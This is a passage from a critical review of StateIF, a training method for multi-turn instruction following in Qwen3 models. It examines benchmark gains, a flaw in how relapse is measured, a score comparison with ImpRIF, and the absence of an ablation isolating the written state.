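Yang trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on five public benchmarks. The models gained an average of 6.4, 10.3 and 12.7 points, respectively, across nine scores. Three of those scores come from SysBench, which tests whether a model follows its system prompt over five turns and showed some of the largest gains. Counting each benchmark once lowers the average gains to 5.7, 8.6 and 11.0 points.

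Much of the improvement is unrelated to changing instructions. ComplexBench and FollowBench state all the constraints in one request, so there is no state to update, but the three models still gained 6.1, 8.7 and 8.6 points on them, in order from smallest to largest. On the three multi-turn benchmarks, they gained 6.5, 11.1 and 14.7 points. The extra benefit in dialogues is therefore negligible for the smallest model and substantial for the largest.

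The clearest result comes from SEQUOR. Between the first and last scored turns of a 30-turn stretch, the share of replies that met every constraint fell by 17.5 percentage points for the untrained 4B model, 15.9 for the 8B and 32.5 for the 32B. After training, it fell by 2.5, 3.0 and 3.0 points. The improvement at 32B is partly due to the untrained model's unusually steep decline, as it began above both smaller models and finished below them.

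Yang interprets the flat curves as showing that the model can keep up while the set of constraints changes. But in the schedule behind these curves, Canaverde and colleagues give three compatible constraints in the first message and never change them. The curves show that StateIF largely stopped rules from fading, which is a considerable achievement, but they don't cover exceptions, expiry or withdrawal. They also end at turn 30, the length of the training dialogues, although SEQUOR's conversations continue to turn 50.

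The other benchmarks don't fill this gap. SEQUOR includes schedules with replaced rules, but its judge doesn't check for relapse. Yang therefore relies on metrics with the same flaw that the paper criticises. The paper has no results on new dialogues of the kind the three agents produce, so it doesn't show whether training reduced relapse, or how often a trained model uses a table again after a request for one "just this once".

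### Comparison with ImpRIF

In *ImpRIF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), a team that includes StateIF's author, trained the same three Qwen3 models on a different skill, following instructions that leave part of a constraint for the model to work out. For example, an instruction might ask for as many bullets as there are letters in the capital of Peru, so the model has to recall "Lima" and count its letters to know that it should write four. In some of the training dialogues, the user adds constraints at each turn and all of them remain in force, with newer ones taking priority.

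StateIF's paper compares the two methods only at 32B. The ImpRIF paper gives scores for the smaller models as well.

| Benchmark | Size | Untrained | ImpRIF | StateIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SysBench, unbroken run of correct turns | 4B | 35.2 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| | 8B | 42.0 | 59.6 | 63.8 |
| | 32B | 50.4 | 69.2 | 75.3 |
| MultiChallenge | 4B | 33.0 | 43.1 | 37.2 |
| | 8B | 37.0 | 48.2 | 43.1 |
| | 32B | 44.2 | 57.8 | 50.9 |
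| ComplexBench | 4B | 77.0 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| | 8B | 81.4 | 83.3 | 84.1 |
| | 32B | 82.0 | 85.2 | 87.1 |
| FollowBench, individual constraints met | 4B | 74.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| | 8B | 77.0 | 81.0 | 86.2 |
| | 32B | 78.6 | 82.4 | 87.5 |

At 32B, StateIF leads on every benchmark except MultiChallenge, where it trails by 6.9 points. It also trails there by 6.0 points at 4B and 5.1 at 8B, so the deficit is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. At 4B, its advantage on SysBench disappears. Both papers report the same scores for the untrained models to two decimals, which suggests that Yang reused them. The comparison is fair only if both papers also used the same judging method.

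Yang explains the MultiChallenge result by saying that none of the benchmark's four categories involves a withdrawn constraint, which is mostly right. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) excludes contradictory follow-ups from the 69 conversations that test whether a model retains an instruction. But in another 41, which involve repeated edits to a text or plan, users often abandon an edit and return to an earlier version, much as a rule applies again after an exception.

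The largest category, with 113 of the 273 conversations, probably matters more. In these, the model has to apply a detail that the user mentioned earlier but didn't state as an instruction. For example, one user says that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes. ImpRIF trains models to infer unstated conditions, while StateIF tracks stated ones. Neither paper gives scores for each category, which would test this explanation.

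### What the written state contributes

StateIF combines new training dialogues, example answers selected from five candidates, a written state, reinforcement learning on the answer, and separate rewards for the reasoning. Yang reports no ablation that removes only the written state, so the gains over an untrained model can't be credited to the state alone. Yang also gives no figures for how accurate the trained models' states are.

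In ImpRIF's ablations, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the same 7,777 problems with different styles of reasoning. Training with ordinary reasoning raised the SysBench score in the table by 3.0 points at 4B, 8.2 at 8B and 12.8 at 32B. Having the reasoning follow an explicit graph of the constraints added another 5.2, 6.2 and 2.2 points. The graph-based reasoning therefore produced well over half of the total gain in the smallest model but only about 15% in the largest.

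If StateIF behaves similarly, the written state may contribute least at 32B, where the total gain is greatest. This is only a guess, because the two methods structure different things. Training a model on the same dialogues with the same outcome reward, but without the written state, would show whether it is correct.
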